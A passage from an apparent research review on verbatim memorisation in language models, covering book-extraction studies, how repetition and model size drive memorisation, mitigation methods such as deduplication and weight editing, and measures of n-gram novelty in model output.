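Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance. They compared the text of each of 30 books with the text of unrelated books and found coverage of 0.9%. When they used the models' outputs for an unrelated book instead, the figure rose to 11.1%. Chance matches are therefore common enough to matter, though they fall well short of the averages of 35.2% and 48.5%. Because outputs about one novel do not contain another novel's characters or events, the check can detect stock phrases but not wording that the summary supplied.

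Another check tested whether the summaries were leaking the text. If they were, we might expect the closest summaries to produce the longest matches. The team found almost no such relationship across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, with every correlation between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence about long matches but much weaker evidence about coverage, because the check uses only the longest match for each passage and leaves out the many short ones.

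The paper also breaks coverage down by the length of the matches, counting each covered word under the longest match that includes it.

| Length of match | Authors not in the extra training: share of covered words | Authors in the extra training: share of covered words |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

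Liu and colleagues cite the 5.6% as evidence that coverage does not come from short, generic matches. The table seems to support Cooper at least as well, since matches of fewer than ten words account for more than three quarters of the covered words in the first group and nearly nine tenths in the second. Some of these matches may well be fragments of memorised text, but nobody can tell how many without a test on unseen books.

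### The long passages

The longest matches run to several hundred words, far more than a summary could supply, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. GPT-4o produced the longest, 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*. DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of Joan Didion's essay on self-respect when given a summary of part of it.

Long matches also allow a sounder estimate of how much of a book these models have memorised. In GPT-4o's outputs, matches of 50 words or more, well above the usual 37-word minimum, covered 68.9% of *Coraline*, Neil Gaiman's short children's novel, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. In Gemini's, they covered 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. Cooper's objections therefore discredit the coverage figures, but they don't refute the claim that a commercial model has memorised large parts of a handful of books.

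These are the extremes. For the 51 books in the first group, multiplying the average coverage by the share in long matches gives about 3% of a book, far below 85–90%. This rough figure probably misses some memorised text, because a model that has memorised a passage can still change a word every few lines.

Even the long matches are scattered across thousands of outputs, among other text not in the book. Someone would need a copy of the book to write the summaries and to put the matches in order. Cooper estimates that the experiments cost about $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. The *Harry Potter* experiment, by contrast, produced one continuous copy from a few words.

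The team also found that the models often reproduced text from a part of the book that the summary did not describe. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. The reproduced passage tended to resemble the requested one in subject. For example, a request for a scene of an argument in a kitchen might produce a different argument from the same novel. Summaries cannot explain this result, because a summary may supply the names that two scenes share, but it can hardly supply 20 consecutive words from a scene that it leaves out.

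Liu and colleagues also compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. The base model reached coverage of 92.0% and produced matching blocks of up to 2,680 words. The assistant version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. An assistant may therefore have memorised a novel even if it never recites it.

### Which books are in the model's memory

The same author can be well represented in a model's memory by one book and barely at all by another. The figures below are for GPT-4o after the extra training, which used only books by Haruki Murakami. (Gemini's figures may be too low for some books, because Google's output filter blocked some of its responses.)

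| Book | Coverage | Longest match (words) | Matches longer than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Atwood, *The Handmaid's Tale* | 72.3% | 425 | 551 |
| Margaret Atwood, *The Testaments* | 37.4% | 31 | 2 |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *Between the World and Me* | 53.8% | 354 | 106 |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates, *The Water Dancer* | 33.4% | 23 | 1 |
| Neil Gaiman, *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| Neil Gaiman, *American Gods* | 49.4% | 181 | 90 |
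| Han Kang, *The Vegetarian* | 31.6% | 41 | 3 |
| Han Kang, *Human Acts* | 25.4% | 15 | 0 |

The two Atwood novels are about the closest these results come to the missing control. They share an author and a setting, and the team used the same kind of summary for both. GPT-4o reproduced hundreds of long passages from *The Handmaid's Tale* and almost none from its sequel, *The Testaments*, yet coverage of the sequel was 37.4%. This suggests that a good part of the 72.3% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* would remain even if the model had memorised little of the book. The comparison is rough because the model has probably seen *The Testaments* too, and some of the short matches with it may be memorised text.

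Models evidently memorise more of famous books. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's average coverage and its number of ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers review books. That figure relies on the disputed measure, and popular fiction may score higher partly because its prose contains more common phrases. Before the extra training, GPT-4o's coverage was already 13.4% for Colleen Hoover's bestseller *It Ends with Us* but only 4.9% for Ian McEwan's *Atonement*.

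Counting only matches longer than 20 words avoids most of this problem, and famous books still have the most matches. *A Game of Thrones* and *Sapiens* are among the top three books in all three models, although the great length of *A Game of Thrones* also raises its count. GPT-4o's outputs contained 772 of these matches for *The Kite Runner* and 716 for *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Literary prestige matters much less. Han Kang won the Nobel Prize in 2024, but GPT-4o produced no match longer than 15 words from her novel *Human Acts*.

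Recent bestsellers are an exception. GPT-4o reproduced no more than 17 consecutive words of either Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis* (2021) or Emily Henry's *Beach Read* (2020). *The Testaments* and *The Water Dancer* both came out in 2019, each well after its author's better-memorised book. People have had less time to quote, teach and copy newer books, and less repetition in the training data is a likely reason for the difference.

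The three companies' models have memorised much the same books. Per-book coverage correlates at 0.90 or above between every pair of models, and the models also tend to reproduce the same words. Some of this agreement could come from the method, because all three models were given the same summaries and could have taken the same phrases from them. But the long matches also come from many of the same titles. Liu and colleagues conclude that the companies trained on many of the same texts, which is the simplest explanation.

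It is harder to establish whether those texts were whole books or quotations on websites. The team searched two collections of web text, of 3.71 and 4.51 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages recovered from each book. About 90% of the very longest had no exact match. But when the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages longer than 150 words had no match, so most of the long passages were on the web in nearly the same form.

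Liu and colleagues also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection, and say the evidence strongly suggests that some of the models learned from complete pirated copies. That may well be right, but the evidence is circumstantial, because the models could have learned the text from elsewhere on the web and the companies have not disclosed what they used.

This uneven memory affects anyone who uses a model to study or write fiction. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better at tasks such as dating a novel when it had memorised the book, so results from well-known books may not carry over to obscure ones. A scholar who tested a model on *The Handmaid's Tale* could easily overestimate how well it would handle a forgotten novel from the same year.

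A novelist who has trained a model to write in a particular author's style may ask for a new scene and receive sentences from an existing one on a similar theme. A reader may notice sentences from *Twilight*, but if the source is less familiar, the novelist may not know that someone else wrote them.

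## Why some texts are memorised and others are not

Repetition in the training data probably explains why GPT-4o memorised one Margaret Atwood novel far better than its sequel. Researchers had measured how repetition affects memorisation some years before anyone tested models on those novels.

### Size, copies and prompt length

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo family, whose models have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of books, web pages and code. The team ran the 50-token test with prompts of varying length. The success rate rose with the size of the model, the number of copies of the passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was roughly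 log-linear, which means that multiplying one of these quantities by a fixed factor added a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate.

A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by about 19 percentage points. Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, so the researchers checked for this effect by running the same passages through GPT-2, an older model family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

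The sample contained far more repeated passages than the Pile does, so 40% is not an estimate for the whole corpus. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of randomly chosen passages when given prompts of 950 tokens, and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2%.

Unlike the other two factors, the length of the prompt affects how much memorised text a model reproduces, not how much it has memorised. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. Any published rate of memorisation therefore applies only to the prompt length used to measure it.

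Later work has mostly confirmed these regularities. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) again found that memorisation grows log-linearly with model size and the number of copies. It also found that models memorised structurally complex passages less often when there were few copies, but that complexity made almost no difference for the most heavily repeated passages.

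Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts) in five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The number of memorised passages grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the data, so a model ten times larger memorised roughly 2.5 to 7 times as many. The largest model had also memorised 93–95% of what the smallest had, so larger models seem to memorise mostly the same texts as smaller ones, plus others.

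Model size doesn't reliably predict memorisation across families, however. Carlini and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models from Meta trained on a deduplicated corpus that only partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. The team couldn't tell whether the deduplication or the different training texts explained the result.

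### Why near-duplicates count

Counting only exact copies of a text understates how often a model has been trained on it. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and added each to a model's training data together with altered copies. They measured how well the model's probabilities distinguished passages in its training data from other passages, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. The figures below are for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

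| Altered copy of a 100-token passage | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced at random | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording matters much more for memorisation than shared meaning. A passage with 15 random words in it increased memorisation more than any of the paraphrases, even though it was partly nonsense. GPT-4o's paraphrases did better than Llama's, probably because they kept more of the original words. If this holds for novels, a misquoted line on a fan site helps a model memorise the real one, while a plot summary does little. The experiments used small models and added the passages after the main pretraining, so larger models may depend more on meaning.

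Near-duplicates are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed near-identical documents. A typical passage with 1,000 exact copies also had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and over 20,000 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeat one template with a new name and a few new facts. An earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found that almost 30% of the duplicated passages in the Pile had at least one near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed. Some of the memorisation that Carlini and colleagues attributed to exact copies may therefore come from near-duplicates.

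### A limited capacity

A model has far less room than its corpus would need. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that room in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to record, and a token with a probability of 1/4 takes two. If a model gives a training text a higher probability than a reference model that knows only the general patterns, the difference is the amount memorised:

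bits memorised = log₂ [ P(text | model) / P(text | reference model) ]

To measure capacity, the team trained small models on random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. As the team added sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

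The team then trained models on web text with every duplicate removed. When the dataset was very small, the models could complete every training passage. As the dataset grew past a model's capacity, the model memorised individual passages less and predicted unseen text better. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. With enough data, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones.

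Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's capacity is 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each token of the corpus. Suppose a typical token takes two bits to store beyond what general knowledge of English supplies. The model could then hold at most 14.4 billion tokens, just under 0.1% of the corpus, even if it stored nothing else.

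That is still the length of about 100,000 novels. This limit rules out memorising most of the web but leaves ample room for a few hundred famous books. Repeated passages are also more useful to store, because a passage that occurs a thousand times takes up no more room than one that occurs once, but storing it improves prediction in a thousand places.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is less certain than the general argument. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and obtained about 0.8. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation. A model also does not store memorised text and grammar separately. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that verbatim recall is hard to prevent because it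 depends on the same abilities as ordinary language modelling.

### When a passage is learned and forgotten

Researchers can use the saved versions of the Pythia models to follow a passage during training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, chose passages that the finished models could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They called a passage "recited" if it occurred more than five times in the corpus and "recollected" otherwise. Two control groups consisted of passages with similar numbers of copies that the models had not memorised.

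In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) on recited passages diverged from the loss on the controls after about 256 steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so after about 1,000. Both points fall within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages. Exact recall of a whole passage took longer because one wrong token spoils it, and by the midpoint of training the model could recite only about half of the passages.

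Pythia's scores on a test of basic grammar also levelled off at around step 10,000, so memorisation and grammar developed over the same period. This doesn't contradict Morris and colleagues, who compared models trained on datasets of different sizes.

The team then separated the change in loss on a passage into the contributions of everything that moved the weights at a given step. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

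change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes for a given change in the weights. The size of the update is how far the weights move. Alignment ranges from −1 to 1. An update with positive alignment improves the model's prediction of the passage, one with negative alignment makes it worse, and one with zero alignment has no effect.

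Alignment separated the groups best. When the model trained on a recited passage, the update's alignment with that passage was 0.3 to 0.4, compared with about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for the controls. Each exposure therefore reinforced memorised passages more than it did the controls.

Updates from the rest of the corpus weakened the model's memory of recited passages. The alignment of these updates with the passages was negative from step 256 onwards and kept falling, so other texts were steadily overwriting what the model had stored. Weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights during training, added to the damage, mostly in the lowest layers. The model retains a recited passage because the next copy repairs the damage. For recollected passages, the alignment with other texts was close to zero, so there was little to repair. Copies therefore appear to prevent forgetting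 as well as teach the passage. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which may help to explain why they memorise more.

The study covered only 32 passages in each group and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The team also simulated the updates at saved points, because they didn't have the full record of training.

### Circuits for memorised text

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M that produce memorised text. Lasy, Knees and Woltran took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could complete perfectly and shortened each prompt until the model departed from the original. For example, a biography says that Kim Woon-sung is a South Korean fencer. The original sentence ends there, but with the shortened prompt the model continued it with "who".

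At each of these forks, the team copied internal signals between similar prompts that led to different continuations, and noted which connections changed the outcome. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, largely accounted for whether the model started on the memorised text, and a circuit of 14 accounted for whether it kept going. Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped the model from continuing a passage, and cut its accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to 12%. The smaller circuit could not make the model start a memorised passage.

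Both circuits performed badly when the team disrupted them in other ways, such as setting signals to zero, so the circuits may partly reflect how the team paired the prompts. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger starts recall of text stored much more widely in the model. The Pythia results are compatible with this. Memorised passages left their strongest traces in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Yet Eichin and colleagues could suppress recall in models of up to 1 billion parameters by disabling a single attention head, a component that carries information between positions.

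### Predicting what a model will memorise

Borkar and colleagues showed that much of what a model will memorise during fine-tuning can be predicted before it starts. For each passage, they measured how far a standard program could compress it and how well the model already predicted it. They also took a single training step on the passage, recorded how much the loss fell, and discarded the step. They then trained a classifier on one completed fine-tuning run to relate these measurements to memorisation, and used it to rank the passages for a new run by how likely they were to be memorised.

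With Pythia 1.4B, the top 1% of the ranking contained 94.6% of the web passages that the model went on to memorise. For conversations with chatbots, it contained only 7.2%. This is partly because the model memorised about 4% of the conversations, so the top 1% could hold at most a quarter of the memorised ones. The memorised conversations were also harder to tell apart from the rest.

In code, mathematics, web pages and old books, the largest group of memorised passages was usually those whose loss fell unusually fast after one training step. These tended to share more eight-token runs with the pretraining corpus than passages learned more slowly. Whether the model then memorised them depended more on repetition within the fine-tuning data, and repeated fragments evidently mattered even when the whole passage was rare. Among fast-learned mathematics passages, the eight-token runs in a typical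 memorised passage occurred about 4,700 times elsewhere in the data, against 35 times for a comparable passage that the model did not memorise.

### Removing text before training

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is the most common remedy. Carlini and colleagues found that a model trained without deduplication had memorised 3.6% of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, while one trained on deduplicated data had memorised 1.2%. Deduplication made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because it had missed many near-duplicates.

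Deduplication also tends to make training more efficient, so developers lose little by doing a moderate amount. SlimPajama's developers discarded 49.6% of the original data, but more than 700,000 passages still occur at least 1,000 times each. Many developers also delete exact repeats of runs of 50 or more tokens. Shilov and colleagues estimate that, for a typical passage repeated this often, doing so would leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits, since four well-spaced changes in 100 tokens are enough to prevent a match. Deleting repeated runs of 20 tokens would catch more, but it would cut sentences out of the middle of documents and discard useful text. Searching a whole corpus by edit distance takes far more computing.

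Borkar and colleagues removed the 10% of fine-tuning passages that their classifier ranked highest. Memorisation of code fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, and of mathematics from 0.86% to 0.01%. Removing a random 10% had little effect. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, worsened by at most 1.6%, and scores on five general tests moved by no more than 1.7 points. The method discards a tenth of the data, which could matter if the developer needs the flagged passages.

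### Changing the training or the weights

Developers can instead alter the loss. A 2024 method called the goldfish loss leaves some tokens of each passage out of the calculation. The model is never trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so it is likely to get them wrong when reproducing it. However, the model also learns from fewer tokens, in harmless texts as well as sensitive ones. Differential privacy is stricter, and limits how much any single training example can affect the model. It slows training and has produced weaker models, and it does little to prevent memorisation of a text with thousands of copies, since each copy counts as a separate example.

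Researchers can edit a trained model's weights to make it less likely to repeat a passage it is known to reproduce. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) first find neurons that help to produce a chosen token of the passage. Each neuron adds a set of numbers, its output vector, to the model's running calculation. The method changes that vector to make the token less likely, but doesn't remove the neuron because it may also contribute to other text.

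The team tried this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce. With up to five changes per passage, the model still reproduced 24.45% of them in at least one of 21 attempts. With up to 20 changes, it reproduced only 2.05%, but it also failed on 53% of the tested predictions that needed the same tokens in other contexts.

Editing more passages also does more damage to the model. After the team had edited 50 passages with up to five changes each, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages, it had risen by 53 on average, with a range of 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. An older method, REVS, caused a rise of only 2.1 but left 26% of the passages recoverable, and it suppressed more than the new method on the three other models tested. Each edit targets 20 tokens, so 100 passages amount to about five pages of a novel, and the new method could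 not remove a whole memorised book.

### Why exact filters miss near-copies

An output filter leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one that checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a run of n tokens from the training data, the filter sets its probability to zero and the model selects another.

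A compact index of the ten-token runs that repeat in the Pile took up 1.6 GB, and an index of every ten-token run took up 40.5 GB. The index blocks every run it contains and occasionally blocks others by mistake. Setting the run length low blocks common phrases, while setting it high lets longer copies through.

The filter worked as designed, but the models still produced close copies. Blocking one token doesn't remove the rest of the passage from the model's memory. The model might write "&" for "and", change a comma or misspell a word, and then return to the original wording, because the preceding text is still almost the same as in training.

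With n = 10, changing one token in every ten is enough to avoid every block. A 50-token passage could therefore pass the filter with five substitutions, which still counts as near-verbatim copying under the usual five-edit tolerance. A filter based on edit distance would catch this copy, but its search would require much more computation, and it would also block more text that merely resembles something in the corpus.

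## How much ordinary output repeats existing wording

People usually ask a chatbot for things like a cover letter, a film review or an explanation of how a refrigerator works. The answers rarely contain long memorised passages, but they may contain runs of eight or ten words that somebody has already published. These short matches are harder to interpret than long ones because people also repeat one another's phrases.

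### N-gram novelty

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in a chosen corpus, usually the model's training data. For example, the ten-word sentence "At the end of the day, the lighthouse swallowed itself" contains six runs of five words. Suppose the corpus contains the first seven words in that order, which include three of those runs, but none of the other three. The sentence's 5-gram novelty is then 50%.

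The measured share of new wording depends heavily on n, the number of words in each sequence checked. Nearly every individual word in a text also appears in a large corpus, but hardly any thirty-word sequence does, so novelty rises from near 0% to near 100% as n grows. A larger corpus lowers measured novelty because it contains more phrases to match.

A count of repeated wording therefore means little without a human baseline. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched Dolma 3, the corpus used to train OLMo 3, for 2,000 everyday English sentences from a collection written by volunteers. They found 826 of them word for word. Web pages that copy the collection may account for some of these, but others are presumably remarks that many people have made. A model that produced the same sentences would appear to be copying. As with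 memorised passages, a control is needed, which here means running the same count on comparable new text by people.

### Two studies with opposite results

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests called RAVEN and applied it to four kinds of model. Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web pages. The team gave each model the openings of 1,000 documents left out of its training data, had it continue each one for roughly 1,000 words, and compared the results with the real continuations.

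In short runs of words, the models' text was less novel than human text. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2–3% of two-word runs were new, compared with 6% in the real articles. For three-word runs, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. Beyond about six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text, but GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages more than 1,000 words long. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the training data caused such copying. The Wikipedia corpus has 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and one 100-word passage that all three Wikipedia models produced occurs 56 times in that corpus.

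Three years later, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) made a similar comparison on a far larger scale in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. They compared the output of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with the 334 billion tokens of the Pile. They wrote a search program, Rusty-DAWG, that finds matches of any length in a time that does not grow with the size of the corpus. Their human baseline was Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date.

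The pattern was almost the reverse of RAVEN's. In text from the largest Pythia model, 8% of two-token runs were new, against 5% in the human text. For runs longer than four tokens, the model's text was less novel than the human text. At ten tokens, 93% of the model's runs were new, against 98% of the human runs, so the share that already existed in the corpus was 7% for the model and 2% for people, more than three times as high. At 100 tokens, 99% of the model's runs and 100% of the human runs were new.

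Duplicated test data probably explains much of the disagreement about long runs. RAVEN's human text came from the same collections as the training data. Merrill and colleagues tried a baseline of that kind, using the part of the Pile set aside for testing. They found that 25% of its 1,000-token documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training part, and 2.4% matched the training data from beginning to end. Pythia's text was more novel than this contaminated baseline at every length. The human text in RAVEN may well have contained similar copies, such as the stock sentences in the Boat Race articles, which would make a model look original by comparison.

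The disagreement about short runs may come more from decoding. McCoy and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable words, while Merrill and colleagues used unrestricted sampling for their main results. When Merrill and colleagues restricted sampling, Pythia's text became less novel than the newer human text at both short and long lengths. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of its ten-token runs were new.

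Larger models also tend to repeat longer runs of existing text. For each token of a text, Merrill and colleagues measured the longest run ending there that also occurs in the corpus. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 4.7 for human text, and 6.2 for the largest Pythia model, which was trained on the same text as the smallest. A small model can therefore look more original than a person, even though the larger model writes better. McCoy and colleagues found that every change to decoding that raised novelty also lowered their estimate of the text's quality.

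### Ordinary requests to chatbots

Both studies used models that only continue text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, instead tested assistants, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. They wrote or collected 3,696 ordinary requests for text such as a travel blog post about Rwanda, a satire about bad coffee or a tutorial on setting up a web server.

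The team's measure, the overlap rate, is the share of a text's characters that lie in strings of at least 50 characters found word for word on the web. Fifty characters is about eight or nine words, much shorter than the 50 tokens usually required. The companies have not disclosed their training data, so the team searched ten terabytes of web pages dating up to March 2022 instead. That search misses anything the models reproduced from newer or private text. The team also discounted wording already in the user's request.

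The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Most of the overlap came from expository writing, which had three to ten times the rate of creative writing. Encyclopaedia articles averaged over 27%, while half of the stories written from Reddit prompts contained no matching string. Logs of real conversations with older models showed similar overall rates.

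Heavy copying was rare. About 2.5% of outputs contained a string of 100 characters that matched text on the web, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote a web-server tutorial with 1,024 characters of existing code. In a few outputs, almost all of the text matched, often because the model had joined long pieces from several pages.

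The average overlap rate counts both memorised text and clichés. GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of pages (the search cut strings at 50 characters). Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", a stock phrase that a model could write without copying a particular source. When Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles about real events, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for events before the models' training cut-off as for later ones, which suggests that memorisation plays a large part.

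The human baseline consisted of stories, explanations and film reviews that people posted online after the models were trained. The median human overlap rate was zero for all three kinds of text. For stories and explanations, the human average was also lower than the models' average. Tone may explain part of this gap, since a chatbot's explanation is usually more formal than a Reddit user's, and formal prose has its own stock phrases.

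Film reviews were the exception, with a human average above 7%. Of the 135 reviews in which at least 80% of the text matched the web, 101 copied older reviews on the same site, IMDb, and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere. So the typical person repeated less published wording than the models did, but a few people plagiarised whole reviews.

When the team told the models to write so that nobody could find even a few words of the answer online, the average overlap rate fell from around 16% to around 6% for Llama 3.1 and by at least three percentage points for GPT and Claude. Even with this instruction, models occasionally reproduced strings of 600–700 characters, so a user who needs original text still has to check the output.

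In newer measurements, Barmina and colleagues avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by checking each model's outputs against an index of its training corpus. They tested OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models, prompting them with everyday sentences and with sentences from documents the models had not seen. They removed any prompt that occurred in the corpus, including the 826 sentences found in Dolma 3.

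| Prompt | Average longest run shared with the corpus | Outputs of 50 or more tokens found whole in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence | 13–18 tokens | at most 0.03% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 25–32 tokens | 0.14–0.52% |

A run of 13–18 tokens is roughly 10 to 13 words, which could as easily be a stock phrase as a memorised one. The low figures for whole outputs are more informative, and they agree with the finding that assistants' answers rarely contain long copies. When given no prompt or just one common word, the models often reproduced as much text as they did when given the opening of a training document. Most of the reproduced text was software licences, code and templates. In the Rusty-DAWG study, Pythia also generated text without a prompt, which may have inflated its long matches.

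### The Creativity Index

N-gram novelty gives a different answer for each value of n. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed a single score, the Creativity Index, which combines several lengths. It rests on a quantity called L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that do not belong to any matching run of L or more words:

L-uniqueness = words in no matching run of at least L words / all words in the text

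Creativity Index = the sum of L-uniqueness for L = 5, 6, …, 12

The lighthouse sentence shows how this works. Its first seven words form a matching run, which leaves three of its ten words outside. For L = 5, 6 and 7, the L-uniqueness is therefore 0.3. For L = 8 to 12, the seven-word run is too short to count, so the L-uniqueness is 1. The index is:

3 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 = 5.9

The highest possible score is 8. If the corpus had contained only the first six words, "At the end of the day", the L-uniqueness would be 0.4 for L = 5 and L = 6, and 1 for the other six lengths, giving an index of 6.8. A writer therefore scores higher by repeating fewer words of a familiar phrase.

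Lu and colleagues compared extracts from published novels, popular modern poems and famous speeches with texts by ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and other models of the period. Each model began with a sentence or line from a human work. They scored each text on the Creativity Index, which is higher when less of the wording appears in a large web corpus. When only exact matches counted, the human texts scored 52.2% higher for novels, 31.1% higher for poems and 115.3% higher for speeches, an average of 66.2%. When close paraphrases also counted, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%.

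The figure for novels is the most reliable because the novels were newer than the web corpus. Many of the poems and speeches were already online, so the team had to remove documents that copied, quoted or cited them before calculating the human scores. As a result, the human texts were checked against a smaller corpus than the models' texts were. The study also compares models with accomplished writers rather than average people.

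Telling ChatGPT to be bold, creative or original made no significant difference to its index. Aerni and colleagues' instruction may have worked better because it was more specific, telling the model to avoid wording that a web search could find, although the models and measures also differed.

### The effect of post-training

Lu and colleagues also compared three models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that uses people's ratings. The index fell by an average of 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases also counted. They suggest that the models learned a style that raters prefer, which would mean that post-training narrowed the models' phrasing more than their content.

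Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a measure based on meaning. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, they studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. For each piece of output, they searched the pretraining corpus for the passage closest in meaning, then divided the similarity score by the typical score for human text that was not in the corpus. A ratio of 1 means the output is about as close to the corpus as human writing is, and a higher ratio means it is less novel.

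When SmolLM continued a human document, its text scored about 1, meaning it was roughly as novel as a person's. Without a document to continue, both model families produced less novel text. The measure also detected reuse over longer stretches than n-gram counts do, because changing a few words breaks a long n-gram match but barely changes the meaning.

On this measure, instruction tuning (post-training on example answers) made the models' output more novel. This does not directly contradict the 30.1% fall, because the two teams studied different kinds of post-training and used different measures. An assistant may use more standard phrases than its base model while its output is less similar to any one passage in the corpus. The largest model Davydov and colleagues tested had only 1.7 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for larger models, including today's largest assistants.

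### New wording and originality

A string of random words would get a perfect Creativity Index, because word matching measures only whether text is new. Psychologists usually require a creative work to be appropriate as well as new.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 by OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, suited its context and seemed original to the writer judging it. The writers judged only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be creative.

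That figure should be compared with the base rate. The writers found only about 7% of all the highlighted expressions original, so even a good measure would pick out many that they did not consider creative. Expressions with unusual wording were more likely to be judged favourably. But about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." Each part of that sentence is ordinary, and the line's effect depends on the story around it.

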